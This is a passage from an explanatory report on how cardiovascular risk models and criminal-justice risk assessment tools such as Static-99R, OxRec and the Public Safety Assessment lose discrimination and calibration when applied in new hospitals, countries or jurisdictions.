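| Distantly related | 717 | −17.2% | −42.3% to 0% | 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.80 |

The small loss in the first row was measured on patients from the developers' own data, so a hospital that borrows a model from elsewhere should not expect it. The hospital can expect the loss in the second row only if someone who knows the disease has looked for differences between its patients and the developers', which can be subtle. For example, many deaths from a heart attack occur in the first day or two, so a model built on patients arriving at the emergency department may do badly on patients already admitted to a ward. One model was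 developed on a trial in which every patient received clot-dissolving drugs. When it was tested on a trial that people could join after leaving hospital, in which fewer than half had received those drugs, its discrimination fell by 24%.

Models developed with sounder methods also lost less accuracy. The researchers scored 556 models on a short checklist of common faults, such as having too few events for the number of predictors or mishandling missing data. Only 20 models had a low risk of bias. Their median loss was 0.9%, compared with 12% for models with a high risk, and a clear gap remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the studies. Twenty models is a small sample, but an adopter can run this check from the developers' paper before collecting any local data.

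The published record may be too favourable, since nobody knows how the 807 untested models would have performed. Only 53% of the validations reported any measure of calibration, and 86% of the models in the registry had no evidence about calibration outside their development data.

### Testing the models on trial data

To fill this gap, the Tufts researchers ran their own validations on patient records from 17 clinical trials. They looked at models for acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and unstable angina), heart failure, and first cardiovascular events in the general population. They could test only about one in six of the 674 candidate models, mainly because the trials had not recorded the predictors that the others needed. A hospital's own records may also lack predictors that a model needs.

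The work produced 158 validations, covering 108 models according to the Tufts report and 104 according to the journal article on the same validations, *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models* (Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues, 2022). The article's count is better to cite, because the report's totals for the three conditions add up to 110 rather than 108. The discrepancy hardly affects the results, which are mostly per validation.

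The median AUC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in the trials, so the models lost nearly half of their advantage over guessing. Part of the reason is that trials have a narrow case mix, which the researchers allowed for with the model-based C statistic. Gulati and colleagues attribute about half of the loss to the narrower case mix. (Van Calster and colleagues put the share at about a third in their summary of this work.)

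Median discrimination again fell much less in the 57 related validations (30%) than in the 101 distantly related ones (55%). Measured against the model-based C statistic, the losses were 11% and 33%. The 11% is close to the 9% loss in published validations on related patients, but the 33% is about twice the published loss for distantly related patients, even though the published figure is not adjusted for case mix.

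The next table shows the results by type of model. A model counts as harmful at a threshold if its net benefit is lower than that of treating everybody or treating nobody, whichever is higher. The researchers tried thresholds of half the event rate, the event rate itself, and twice the event rate.

| Type of model | Validations | Median loss of discrimination | Median calibration slope | Harmful at half the event rate | Harmful at the event rate | Harmful at twice the event rate |
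|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute coronary syndrome | 28 | 24% | 0.84 | 32% | 0% | 25% |
| Acute heart failure | 14 | 40% | 0.87 | 29% | 29% | 57% |
| Chronic heart failure | 28 | 55% | 0.46 | 64% | 4% | 43% |
| First cardiovascular event | 88 (62 for harm) | 60% | 0.62 | 66% | 8% | 50% |

For acute coronary syndrome, the median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.70. Nearly all of this loss came from the narrower case mix, since the model-based C statistic, which estimates the discrimination expected from the change in case mix alone, was 0.71. For first cardiovascular events, the median AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.63, and case mix explained only about half of the drop.

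Calibration was poor almost everywhere. At the median, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was half the event rate, so in a population where 10% of people have the event, a typical prediction would be wrong by five percentage points. This error was about as large in related populations as in distantly related ones, although the models ranked patients by risk somewhat better in the related ones.

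Of the 132 validations with enough information to calculate net benefit, only 22 (17%) were beneficial or neutral at all three thresholds. When Gulati and colleagues considered every threshold from half the event rate to twice the event rate, 91% of the models were harmful at one or more thresholds.

Most of the harm occurred when the risk threshold for treatment was far from the average event rate. Suppose 10% of patients will have an event and a treatment is worth giving to anyone with a risk above 5%. Without a model, the sensible policy is to treat everybody. A model can improve on that only by identifying people whose risk is below 5%, and if it gives a 4% risk to people whose true risk is 8%, they miss a treatment they should have had. When the threshold is close to the average risk, neither treating everybody nor treating nobody works well, so even a mediocre model can help. The researchers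 conclude that models with ordinary performance should generally be used only for decisions where the threshold is near the average risk, especially when nobody can adjust the models to local data.

Several features of the study limit how far these figures apply elsewhere. Ordinary hospitals have a wider mix of patients than trials do, so the raw losses of 30% and 55% are probably too pessimistic for them. The losses after allowing for case mix are a better guide. Many of the trials were old, and treatment has changed since. The researchers also used whichever trials they could obtain and whichever models suited those trials, so the 17% does not estimate the share of all cardiovascular models that are safe to use. The three thresholds also did not come from real treatment decisions.

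But the narrow case mix cannot explain the harm by itself. A model whose predicted risks are all correct never does worse than treating everybody or nobody, no matter how similar the patients are. Harm therefore requires wrong predictions, although a narrow case mix leaves less benefit to offset them. Adjusting the models to the new data removed much of the harm, which also suggests that calibration was a large part of the problem.

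### The range to expect in the next setting

The median loss doesn't show how far a single adopter's result might fall from it. In *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model*, Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2024) measured how much the same model's AUC varies between settings, using 1,603 validations of 469 models from the Tufts registry. Half of the models had only one validation, which can't reveal any variation, so they estimated the typical amount from all 469 models together. The standard deviation between settings (τ) was 0.055 on average. This is larger than the median loss, which is 0.033 for a model that starts at an AUC of 0.80.

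The value of τ limits what earlier validations can reveal about the next setting. Suppose a model's true AUC varies around its own average with standard deviation τ, and each study measures the AUC in one setting with standard error s. The average of n equally large studies then has a variance of (τ² + s²)/n. The true AUC in the next setting differs from the model's average with a further variance of τ². The 95% prediction interval combines the two:

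average AUC ± 1.96 × √[τ² + (τ² + s²)/n]

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same, so the interval can never be narrower than ±1.96 × 0.055, or about ±0.11. In the table, s is 0.035, roughly the standard error for a study of the registry's median size (861 people and 68 events).

| Earlier validations | Uncertainty about the average AUC | Uncertainty about the AUC in the next setting |
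|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.13 | ±0.17 |
| 5 | ±0.06 | ±0.12 |
| 20 | ±0.03 | ±0.11 |
| 100 | ±0.01 | ±0.11 |

A model with an average AUC of 0.73 across a hundred studies could have an AUC anywhere from 0.62 to 0.84 in the next hospital. One median-sized study at that hospital would narrow the uncertainty from ±0.11 to about ±0.07. The hospital would learn less from any number of studies elsewhere, because accuracy varies between settings.

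A model's first validation can be misleading, as it was for CRUSADE, a score for the risk of major bleeding in patients with a certain type of heart attack. A Spanish study published a year after the score found an AUC of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.87). Eight more validations followed, with AUCs from 0.51 to 0.81. The average of all nine was 0.69, and its confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.76 did not overlap with the first study's. The prediction interval for the AUC in a new setting ran from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.89, which is very good.

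A more cautious reader of the Spanish study in 2010 could have assumed that CRUSADE varied as much as a typical model. With τ at 0.055, the formula gives a prediction interval of 0.66 to 0.98. That includes the later average of 0.69, but only four of the eight later results, because CRUSADE varied more than most models, with an estimated τ of 0.09. The reader could also have noticed that 0.82 was well above the registry's average of about 0.73 and was probably partly luck. Adjusting for that, as van Leeuwen and colleagues recommend, lowers the best guess for CRUSADE's average to about 0.78.

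The researchers checked their approach by using each model's earlier validations to predict the result of one they had left out. When only one study exists, the usual statistical methods assume no variation between settings, and their intervals missed the next result far too often. Intervals that assumed a τ of 0.055 contained the next result close to 95% of the time. The usual random-effects method, which estimates τ from the model's own studies, became reliable with about five validations, but only 15% of the models had that many.

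EuroSCORE had 83 validations in this analysis, enough to estimate its average AUC almost exactly, but its AUC at a new hospital was still uncertain. In the full registry its AUCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.90, though some of that spread must be due to chance in small studies. Within Britain and Ireland, its AUC stayed within a narrow range for a decade. A British surgeon would have learned more from those national figures than from the worldwide range.

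This example also shows why an adopter can sometimes assume a range narrower than ±0.11. The estimate of τ combines similar and dissimilar settings, and includes differences in case mix that an adopter can measure in advance. Van Leeuwen and colleagues had no patient records, so they couldn't separate case mix from real failures of the models. The full range best describes the uncertainty of someone who knows a model's record but nothing about the new setting. It also matters less for a strong model, since one that averages 0.90 is unlikely to fall below 0.79.

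### Framingham and the pooled cohort equations

The registry contains little data on calibration, but one family of models has a long record of calibration results. The Framingham models estimate a person's ten-year risk of coronary heart disease from data on residents of a Massachusetts town. Their American successors, the pooled cohort equations of 2013, also cover stroke. US guidelines recommended that doctors consider cholesterol-lowering treatment when the equations gave a risk of at least 7.5%.

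*Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations* (Damen, Pajouheshnia and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 112 external validations of two Framingham models and the pooled cohort equations. All three models overestimated risk on average. The pooled ratios of observed to expected events ranged from 0.58 for men in both Framingham models to 0.79 for women in the later one. At a ratio of 0.58, a man with a predicted risk of 10% has an actual risk of about 6%, so the model places him above the treatment threshold when his actual risk is below it.

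The errors differed by region. The older Framingham model overestimated risk more in Europe than in the United States, although there were few studies in each group. The pooled cohort equations predicted too few events in one Chinese and one Korean population. The calibration slope was close to 1 in most cases, so the predictors still had roughly the right weight and the error was mainly in the baseline risk. The pooled cohort equations for women were an exception, with a slope of about 0.8.

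To see what this meant for treatment, Damen and colleagues compared predicted and observed risks in groups of people with similar predictions. For 82% of people, both figures were on the same side of the 7.5% threshold. For 17%, the prediction was above the threshold and the observed risk below it, which would tend to cause overtreatment. The reverse was true for only 1%.

The review could not establish why the models overestimated risk. Some of the development data dated from the 1970s, before statins, and better treatment since then should have prevented many of the predicted events. That would fit the finding that overestimation was worst in high-risk people, who are the most likely to be treated. But the review found no clear relation between the size of the error and the year a study began recruiting. Some validations may also have missed events or defined them more narrowly. Half the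 validations of the older Framingham model left out angina, which the original model had counted, and this alone would lower the O/E ratio.

Researchers often failed to look for such errors or correct them. In *Research inefficiencies in external validation studies*, Ban, Abel and colleagues (2024) examined 40 external validation studies of the older Framingham model. Seventeen reported no measure of calibration. In 27, the researchers concluded that the model performed poorly but did not adjust it. These results later helped to justify 20 new models, which then needed external validation themselves.

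### Newer equations

In 2023, the American Heart Association published the PREVENT equations to replace the pooled cohort equations. According to *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, the developers used data on 3.28 million US adults from 25 datasets collected between 1992 and 2017. They left out race as a predictor, added kidney function, and allowed for the chance that a person dies of something else first. The 2026 US cholesterol guideline recommends PREVENT, as *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline* explains.

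*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (2025) compared the new PREVENT equations with the older pooled cohort equations in 298,276 US patients from several racial and ethnic groups. The two sets of equations ranked patients by risk about equally well. The pooled cohort equations overestimated risk in every group, while PREVENT's predictions were close to the observed risks in most groups.

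Which equations are better calibrated can depend on what the doctor wants to know. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (2025) found that the pooled cohort equations overestimated risk across all patients but were nearly right for most of those who took no statins. PREVENT underestimated risk in the same group. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs the patient's risk without one, so a model that matches the average outcome under current treatment may give too low a figure.

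PREVENT is also less accurate for some groups within its own country. *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* (2026) reports that recent validations found it underestimating risk in Black patients, veterans, socially disadvantaged groups, and people with Medicaid or no insurance. One reason suggested in the paper is that PREVENT treats all deaths from other causes as a single category, so its allowance for them reflects the mixture of cancer, injury, overdose and suicide in the development data. According to the paper, PREVENT should therefore underestimate cardiovascular risk where overdose, suicide and injury are more common, and standard recalibration cannot correct this. The explanation is still a proposal, and missing predictors could produce a similar error.

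*Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test outside the United States. The study followed 79,497 adults in the Kailuan community in China for up to ten years. It tested the two American sets of equations and China-PAR, which Chinese researchers developed from Chinese cohorts. The C statistics in the table are a version of the AUC that accounts for when events occur.

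| Equations | C statistic, men | C statistic, women | O/E ratio, men | O/E ratio, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled cohort equations | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| China-PAR | 0.685 | 0.738 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| PREVENT | 0.685 | 0.737 | 1.29 | 1.03 |

An adopter who looked only at discrimination would have had no reason to prefer one set of equations over another, but for every 100 cardiovascular events among the men, the pooled cohort equations predicted about 154 and PREVENT about 77. Part of PREVENT's shortfall may arise because the researchers calculated the observed risk as if people who died of other causes could still have had an event. That raises the observed figure, though probably not by enough to explain most of the gap.

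The locally developed model, China-PAR, was also inaccurate. It predicted almost twice as many events among the women as occurred, while an earlier study of another Chinese cohort had found that it underestimated women's risk by 40%. The pooled cohort equations also erred in opposite directions in different Chinese populations, predicting too few events in the one that Damen and colleagues reviewed and too many in Kailuan. Knowing that a population is Chinese is therefore not enough to tell whether a model will overestimate or underestimate its risk. Four-fifths of the Kailuan participants were men, and all came from one community, so these ratios may not hold elsewhere in the country.

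This makes it harder to correct models for a whole region. *External validation and comparison of six cardiovascular risk prediction models* (2025), which tested models in Colombia, suggests that other Latin American countries could use them after multiplying the predictions by a factor to correct the overestimation. A single factor would not have worked in Kailuan, where China-PAR's predictions needed multiplying by 0.82 for men and 0.52 for women.

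Similar problems arise in Britain. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison* (Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues, 2026) tested PREVENT, the European SCORE2 and the British QRISK3 on volunteers in UK Biobank, a large health study. The models tended to overestimate risk, especially in older people, even though the study used the version of SCORE2 meant for low-risk countries. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than the British public, which may explain some of the overestimation.

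In UK Biobank, none of the three models had an AUC above 0.75 in women or 0.70 in men. In its developers' own validation, PREVENT had scored 0.79 in women and 0.76 in men, and QRISK3 had scored 0.86 in men. QRISK3's AUC in men was therefore at least 0.16 lower in UK Biobank, even though the model was built for the UK. Its developers had included adults aged 25 to 84, whereas UK Biobank recruited people aged about 40 to 69, and age is one of the strongest predictors of cardiovascular disease.

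## How criminal-justice tools perform in other jurisdictions

Tools that predict reoffending or missed court dates usually start with lower discrimination than cardiovascular models, so it has less room to fall in a new jurisdiction. Few have an AUC above 0.75, even in favourable tests. Static-99R, OxRec and the PSA have been tested in enough places to show how such tools perform outside the jurisdictions where they were developed.

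### Static-99R and the rate attached to a score

Static-99R estimates how likely a man convicted of a sexual offence is to commit another. An assessor adds up points for facts such as earlier convictions and having had a male victim, then looks up the total in a table of norms, which give the share of people with that score who reoffended in past samples. Parole boards use the result, and so do courts deciding whether to hold someone in civil commitment after a prison sentence.

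The Static-99's ranking of offenders by risk has held up well in many countries. *Testing the Static-99R as a Global Screen*, a Norwegian study, cites a review of 70 samples in which the original Static-99 predicted sexual reoffending in 13 countries, including Canada, Germany and Japan.

The norms have not held up as well. Helmus, Hanson and colleagues (2012), in *Absolute recidivism rates predicted by Static-99R and Static-2002R*, combined 23 samples totaling 8,106 people scored on Static-99R or the related Static-2002R. Both tools ranked people very consistently across the samples, but the reoffending rate at any given score varied widely. The researchers warn that this makes it hard to tell a court how likely a person is to reoffend.

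Some of that variation could have come from mixing ordinary prisoners with groups that someone had selected for high risk. Lee and Hanson (2021), in *Updated 5-Year and New 10-Year Sexual Recidivism Rate Norms for Static-99R*, therefore used only "routine" samples, which are close to random selections from a whole correctional system. They had 12 of these, with 7,224 people, and fitted the same equation in each:

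log-odds of reoffending = B0 + B1 × (score − 2)

The risk for a person with the median score of 2 (B0) varied significantly between samples, but the effect of each extra point (B1) varied no more than chance would produce. So the same score corresponded to different risks in different places, even with the high-risk groups excluded.

This can change the score at which a parole board should act. Lee and Hanson's pooled five-year rates are 4.6% for a score of 2 and 17.6% for a score of 6, so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 1.45. At these rates, a board that acts when the risk is at least 15% would act on scores of 6 and above. If everyone's odds were half as high, it should start at 8, and if they were twice as high, at 4.

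The choice of norms can matter as much as the jurisdiction. Under the norms published in 2016, a score of 2 meant a five-year risk of 5.6% in routine samples and 11.3% in samples selected for high risk. The difference is small at scores of 6 and above, so each point separates people less sharply in the high-risk samples. Lee and Hanson recommend the routine norms unless an assessor has strong reasons to use the high-risk norms.

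The norms also go out of date. Between 2016 and 2021, the routine five-year rate fell from 5.6% to 4.6% for a score of 2 and from 20.5% to 17.6% for a score of 6. *Long Term Recidivism Rates Among Individuals at High Risk to Sexually Reoffend* notes that the 2016 norms overestimated rates in recent samples.

Direct tests of calibration are rare. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found two, both from the United States. In one, which followed 17,455 men, the norms predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were, an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of 0.53. The other, in California, had an O/E ratio of 0.77, but it included only 475 men, so the true ratio could have been anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.15.

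Some apparent errors of this kind come from gaps in the follow-up. Lee and Hanson describe unexpectedly low reoffending rates among Latino men in the United States. The government had deported some of them, so they could not be rearrested there. Once researchers excluded the deported men, the rates were comparable with the norms. A jurisdiction that did not exclude them might have lowered its risk estimates for Latino men who stayed in the country.

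How well Static-99R ranks people by risk may vary more than the developers' analyses suggest. Published AUCs run from 0.55 in a Canadian sample (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.65) to 0.824 in a Californian one. A review cited these two results as evidence that the tool's discrimination differs between studies, on the grounds that their confidence intervals do not overlap. But the interval printed in the review for the Californian result is 0.608 to 0.742, which excludes 0.824 and overlaps with the Canadian interval. At least one of the Californian figures must be wrong, so this comparison can't establish whether discrimination differs. There is much more data behind the finding that recidivism rates differ at the same score.

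### OxRec in four countries

OxRec estimates the probability that a person leaving prison will commit a violent offence within one or two years. Its developers built it from Swedish national registers, using 14 predictors such as age, earlier violent crime, employment and drug use. Because it gives probabilities, researchers can test its calibration directly, and they have done so in the Netherlands, England and Tajikistan.

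| | Sweden | Netherlands | England | Tajikistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People released from prison | Over 14,000 | 9,072 | 1,770 | 970 |
| Violent reoffending within 1 year | 12% | – | 31% | 15% |
| Violent reoffending within 2 years | 21% | 16% | 43% | – |
| AUC of the original model | 0.76 (2 years) | 0.68 (2 years) | 0.71 (both) | 0.69 (1 year) |
| Original predictions | – | Too high | Too low | Too low |

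The Swedish AUC comes from people the developers held out when building the model. Measured as the AUC's distance above 0.5, OxRec's discrimination was about 31% lower in the Netherlands and 19% lower in England than in Sweden. In Tajikistan it was about 21% lower, compared with a Swedish one-year AUC of 0.74. These losses are somewhat larger than the median of 17% for cardiovascular models tested on distantly related patients, but well within the usual range.

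The predictions were wrong on average in all three countries, for different reasons.

OxRec predicted too many violent reoffenders in the Netherlands. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019) found in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* that the error closely followed the difference in reoffending rates between Sweden and the Netherlands. The error was largest for the 6,329 people on probation, a group OxRec was not built for. Only 11% of them reoffended violently within two years.

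The researchers corrected the model without changing the weight of any one predictor relative to the others. OxRec calculates risk as

risk = 1 − S^exp(L)

where L is the weighted sum of a person's predictors and S is the chance that someone with L = 0 will not reoffend in the period. The Dutch correction for two-year violent reoffending by former prisoners raised S from 0.6775 to 0.7810 and multiplied L by 0.76. The table shows the effect, leaving out a tiny adjustment for missing data on immigration.

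| L | Risk with the Swedish formula | Risk with the Dutch formula |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 13% | 11% |
| 0 | 32% | 22% |
| 1 | 65% | 41% |

The new value of S lowers everyone's predicted risk. The multiplier brings high and low predicted risks closer together, because the predictors as a group were less informative in the Netherlands than in Sweden. Neither change affects who ranks above whom, so the AUC stayed at 0.68.

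After the correction, the average prediction matched the average outcome. The highest predictions were probably still a little too high, since only 27% of the people with a predicted risk above 30% reoffended violently (95% confidence interval 23% to 32%). That group included just 12% of all the violent reoffenders, so a prison service that offered help only to people above 30% would miss the other 88%, even if the predictions were accurate on average.

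In *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023) followed people released into the Thames Valley, a police area west of London. They counted anyone the police suspected of a violent offence as reoffending, while the Swedish researchers had counted only people who were convicted. They report that the actual risk was two to three times the predicted risk, a difference of about 20 percentage points. They attribute this difference largely to the wider definition, because official reoffending rates in the two countries are similar.

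Recalibration corrected the average here too, but changed what the tool predicts. A 40% risk from the English version means a 40% chance of a police suspicion or a conviction. Anyone who read it as the risk of conviction alone would overestimate that risk, perhaps by a wide margin. The researchers also had no data on education, income or severe mental disorder, so they gave everyone the Swedish average for each. They identified drug and alcohol problems from warnings that police and custody staff had recorded, instead of from diagnoses.

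A similar base rate is not enough to keep a model calibrated in a new country, as OxRec's results in Tajikistan show. *Predicting Violent Reoffending in Individuals Released From Prison in a Lower-Middle-Income Country* (2022) reports that 15% of people returned to prison for a violent crime within a year, close to the 12% who reoffended violently in Sweden. The original model still underestimated risk at every level. Only 8% of the people in Tajikistan had an earlier conviction for violence, compared with 53% in Sweden, and 85% had served at least two years, compared with 4%. The model therefore rated many of them as low-risk.

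The study's measure of this error, a "calibration in the large" of 1.76, appears to be a calibration intercept, though it is easy to misread as a ratio of observed to predicted events. A perfect ratio would be 1, but the corrected model has a value of 0. As an intercept, 1.76 would mean that the actual odds were almost six times the predicted odds. The English study has the same problem, since it defines the measure as a ratio and reports 1.72 and 1.73, but gives a value of 0 after recalibration.

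In Tajikistan, time spent in prison had a different relation to reoffending, so the researchers had to estimate new weights for it as well as change the baseline and the multiplier. They suggest the relation differed because a mass amnesty in October 2019 released many people before the end of their sentences. The AUC rose only from 0.69 to 0.70.

These results are evidence that OxRec can rank people leaving prison by risk of reoffending at least moderately well in very different countries, but they are weaker evidence that its corrected probabilities will be accurate. In England and Tajikistan, the researchers checked the corrected model on the same people whose outcomes they had used to correct it, so its average prediction was almost guaranteed to be close to the actual reoffending rate. A test on people released in a later year would be more convincing.

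### The Public Safety Assessment from place to place

The PSA has been transferred between American counties rather than between countries. It gives scores, not probabilities, so the best available check on its calibration is to compare how often people with the same score fail in different places.

The table gives the AUCs for each outcome. New Mexico's tests covered only felony cases. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) tested the tool in Multnomah County, Oregon, on misdemeanours as well as felonies.

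| Place | Cases | Missed court | New arrest | New violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernalillo County, New Mexico (2017–2020) | 10,289 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| First District, New Mexico | 2,619 | 0.704 | 0.682 | 0.611 |
| Thirteenth District, New Mexico | 8,253 | 0.700 | 0.666 | 0.574 |
| Multnomah County, Oregon (2023–2025) | 7,077 | 0.633 | 0.658 | 0.524 |

Severson and colleagues also cite AUCs of 0.67 to 0.70 from Kentucky. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) repeated the earlier test with 22,387 bookings and found AUCs of 0.58 to 0.69 for the three outcomes.

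Scores for missed court and new arrest therefore rank people better than chance everywhere in the table, but not equally well. The differences are larger for felony cases alone. In Multnomah County, the AUC for felony defendants was 0.587 for missed court and 0.592 for new arrests, compared with about 0.70 and 0.67 in the two New Mexico districts. Lovins and Magnuson suggest that felony cases last longer and have more hearings, which gives even low-scoring people more chances to miss court or be arrested. They call this evidence "weak" but still recommend that the county keep using the PSA in its current form.

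Researchers label AUCs on different scales, which can also make tools look more alike than they are. Lovins and Magnuson call the county's AUC of 0.633 for missed court appearances "acceptable", but it would fall just short of "fair" on the scale used in New Mexico. An adopter should compare the AUCs rather than the labels.

#### What each score means

The next table shows how often people with each score failed. The New Mexico figures combine the First and Thirteenth Districts.

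| Score | Missed court, New Mexico | Missed court, Multnomah | New arrest, New Mexico | New arrest, Multnomah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 14.5% | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 16.8% | 25.5% | 12.2% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 27.2% | 27.8% | 20.3% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 36.7% | 35.3% | 28.1% | 25.9% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 43.6% | 34.0% | 30.1% |
| 6 | 51.5% | 43.2% | 40.4% | 32.4% |

In both New Mexico and Multnomah County, failure generally becomes more common as the score rises. But the rates for missed court vary less from score to score in Multnomah County. New Mexico's percentages would be too low for people there with low scores and too high for people with high ones. A line through the six pairs of rates has a calibration slope of roughly 0.6. The rates for new arrests are more similar in the two places, especially at scores of 1, 3 and 4.

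Differences in definitions could explain some of this. Multnomah County counted a missed court date only if the court issued a warrant, and a new arrest only if it led to a jail booking. New Mexico's researchers also counted new charges without an arrest. In Multnomah, people with the lowest score missed court in 14.5% of all cases, but in at least 16.8% of felony cases and at least 20.3% of misdemeanour cases. All three figures can be right only if the sample includes cases that are neither felonies nor misdemeanours, perhaps because prosecutors never filed a charge.

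The same score can correspond to different risks, even in two districts of one state. The rate of missed court appearances was fourteen percentage points higher in the First District than in the Thirteenth. The First District's average score was also higher, at 3.15 against 2.66 among everyone assessed. But the rate rises by about eight percentage points with each one-point increase in score, so the difference in scores would account for only about four of the fourteen percentage points. Most of the remaining gap must come from people with the same score missing court more often in the First District.

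Predictors may also work differently across New Mexico. Severson and colleagues found that the PSA's age factors had almost no relation to new arrests in Bernalillo County. In the First and Thirteenth Districts, age was among the most important predictors of new arrests. The researchers used different methods in the two places, so the difference warrants a closer look but doesn't prove that age matters less in Bernalillo County.

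#### Base rates

The base rates for each outcome do not rise and fall together.

| Place | Missed court | New arrest | New violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First District, New Mexico | 35% | 24% | 6% |
| Thirteenth District, New Mexico | 21% | 18% | 6% |
| Fulton County, Georgia | 16% | 24% | 7% |
| Multnomah County, Oregon | Not stated | 17% | 6% |

The Fulton County figures come from *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment* (DeMichele, Tueller and colleagues, 2023), which used court and arrest records to follow 20,209 people released from jail in 2017 and 2018. The Multnomah figures are calculated from the rates and group sizes that Lovins and Magnuson report. Fulton County and New Mexico's First District had the same rate of new arrests, but people in the First District were more than twice as likely to miss court. So an adopter could not treat one place as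 riskier overall and raise or lower all the PSA's scores together.

All these tests leave out people who stayed in jail, although judges also see those people when they decide whom to release. In Fulton County, 70% of detained people had an earlier misdemeanour conviction, compared with 47% of those released. If a county began to release more people, the tool would have to score people unlike those in its tests, and the known failure rates might no longer apply.

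#### The violence flag

The PSA's violence flag has performed worst in every jurisdiction in the table. In Multnomah County, 10.1% of flagged people had a new violent arrest, compared with 5.8% of those not flagged. The county had already decided not to show the flag to judges, and Lovins and Magnuson support that decision.

The rarity of violence cannot fully explain why the flag does badly, though researchers in both states suggest it as the reason. The AUC does not depend on the base rate; for a yes-or-no flag, it is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The rates above imply that in Multnomah County the flag identified only about 11% of the people later arrested for a violent offense and had a specificity of 93%, which gives an AUC of 0.52. In the two New Mexico districts, it identified about 28% and had a specificity of 88%, which gives 0.58.

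A flag that marks so few people misses most of the violence. Severson and colleagues mention that a yes-or-no result is cruder than a scale. In Fulton County, DeMichele and colleagues used a violence score from 1 to 6. Such a score can distinguish between people whom the flag would group together, so its AUC is not directly comparable with the flag's.

Counties also define violent offences differently. Multnomah and Fulton Counties each wrote their own list, and Fulton's is slightly shorter than the one from Arnold Ventures, the foundation that developed the PSA. Using the longer list would have raised Fulton's rate of new violent arrests, although DeMichele and colleagues report that their results did not change substantially. The PSA's factors include current and past violence, so the choice of list can change people's scores as well as their recorded outcomes.

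### Tools used at sentencing

In a wider 2022 review, Fazel and colleagues looked for tests of 11 tools that inform sentencing and found 36 studies, with 597,665 people in seven countries. They focused on the 16 studies that had more than 500 people and no tool developer among the authors. The AUCs in those studies ranged from 0.57 to 0.75.

The tool with the most evidence was the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which combines criminal history with personal circumstances such as employment and drug use. Six of the larger independent studies tested it, five in the United States and one in Australia. Their AUCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.69 and averaged 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.68).

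The plausible range of AUCs for one further jurisdiction is wider, from about 0.55 to 0.73. The six results suggest a standard deviation between studies of about 0.04 to 0.05, slightly less than the 0.055 that van Leeuwen and colleagues found for cardiovascular models. This is a rough calculation from few studies, which counted different events, from a new arrest to a return to prison. Still, an average of 0.64 does not rule out a result close to chance in the next jurisdiction.

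A court may still do better with a low-AUC tool than with none. Fazel and colleagues cite research in which structured tools are typically more accurate than unaided human judgment. Whether a tool keeps that advantage in a new jurisdiction depends on how well local judges and probation officers predict, which AUCs from other places don't measure.

The Post Conviction Risk Assessment had the best average in the review, 0.73. It was built for the US federal probation system, and both of the larger independent studies tested it there. The result therefore shows that the tool works for the agency it was designed for. It can't be compared fairly with results for tools used in a different state or country from the one they were built for, and it may not tell us much about how the tool would perform in a state court.

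Only the two Static-99 studies reported calibration, so a court cannot judge directly from the other 34 whether a stated risk is accurate. Most studies also did not report false positives or false negatives. A court could learn from them that people who reoffended tended to have higher scores, but not how many of the people labelled high-risk never reoffended.

Fazel and colleagues judged 14 of the 16 larger independent studies to be at high risk of bias. For ten of these, one reason was that the researchers had records of new offences from only one state or region, so anyone who moved away and reoffended elsewhere was counted as not reoffending. Missing these offences could make a tool look better or worse, depending on who moves. It also lowers the recorded reoffending rate, so norms from such a study would be too low for a jurisdiction with national records. The reviewers concede that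 their checklist comes from medicine and may be too strict for studies of crime.

#### Small studies and studies by developers

Smaller studies tended to report higher AUCs. Including studies of 500 people or fewer raises the number of independent Static-99 studies from 4 to 11, and the added studies typically gave better results. *A Static-99R Validation Study on Individuals With Mental Disorders*, a recent example, followed 100 people in Sweden for five years and reported an AUC of 0.79. Its published percentages imply that only 11 of them reoffended, so one or two different outcomes could have changed the AUC noticeably.

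Fazel and colleagues found no clear statistical sign that unfavourable studies had gone unpublished, although such tests are weak with so few studies. Small research projects may also differ from everyday practice, for instance because researchers train assessors more carefully. The 2019 Dutch paper on OxRec cites two tools that rely on trained assessors, the HCR-20 and the PCL-R, which had AUCs of around 0.70 in mostly small research studies. In later field studies, the HCR-20's AUC was 0.60 among forensic psychiatric patients in Belgium, and the PCL-R's was 0.55 among released prisoners. An adopter should therefore give more weight to tests in which ordinary staff did the scoring.

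Studies written or co-written by a tool's developer also tended to report higher AUCs. The highest AUC for Static-99 came from one of these studies, which was small. For two of the 11 tools, OASys in England and Wales and the Ohio Risk Assessment System, every eligible study was the developers' own. Two other tools, including Indiana's statewide system, had no eligible studies.

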